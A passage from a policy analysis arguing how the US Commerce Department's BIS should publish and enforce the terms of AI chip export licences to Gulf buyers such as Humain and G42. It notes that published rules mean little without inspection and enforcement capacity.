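The material in the last column must remain available to Congress, because the Export Control Reform Act entitles the relevant committees to request it. BIS would send them the middle column routinely, perhaps every six months, and provide the last column only on request. Committee staff could read a network plan in a secure room without keeping a copy.

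Some terms could be either published or kept secret. A major shareholder's name should normally be public, since it is often in company records. A large lender's name is more sensitive during negotiations, but BIS could publish it once the loan is signed. If a company asks BIS to keep something secret, it should have to explain what harm disclosure would cause and for how long. Without a time limit, officials may keep a delivery figure secret years after the chips have become obsolete.

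For Humain's planned Vera Rubin chips, the public would learn the approved quantity, the security standard and the deadline for BIS's decision. The committees would also learn the name of the American tenant if it had Chinese links, and whether BIS had excused Humain from any requirement. Only inspectors would receive the serial numbers. A bank could judge the project from the public information, and a competitor would gain little from it.

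BIS could apply the scheme to new Saudi licences by making the buyer's consent to publication a licence condition. The commerce secretary could approve the release of older terms under the national-interest exception. G42's April 2027 renewal is the best opportunity in the UAE, because BIS has to decide what to put in the company's entry anyway.

### Published terms without enforcement

BIS's published rules did not lead to quick action against Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury, State and Defense departments had wanted to restrict the company for months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former Commerce officials allege that the department failed to act on evidence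 of smuggling. Bessent was blaming another department and the former officials may have grievances, but a lack of published rules does not seem to have been the main problem.

The chip sales to China raise a similar concern. BIS published requirements for customer screening, yet companies still named two suspected fronts in their applications and rated every sale as low risk. Written standards still depend on officials to check the companies' answers.

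A longer list of public requirements would also give BIS more to check with the same number of inspectors. The American Security Project notes that the bureau had layoffs and a $20 million budget cut in 2025. The group asked for clearer terms and also supported raising the bureau's 2026 budget from $171 million to $303 million.

Publication could weaken deterrence if nobody enforced the terms, because Gulf companies could see that a competitor had missed its security assessment and still received its next delivery. BIS should therefore publish its own record alongside the buyers' obligations, including how many inspections it has completed, how many serious findings remain open and how long each has gone without a decision.
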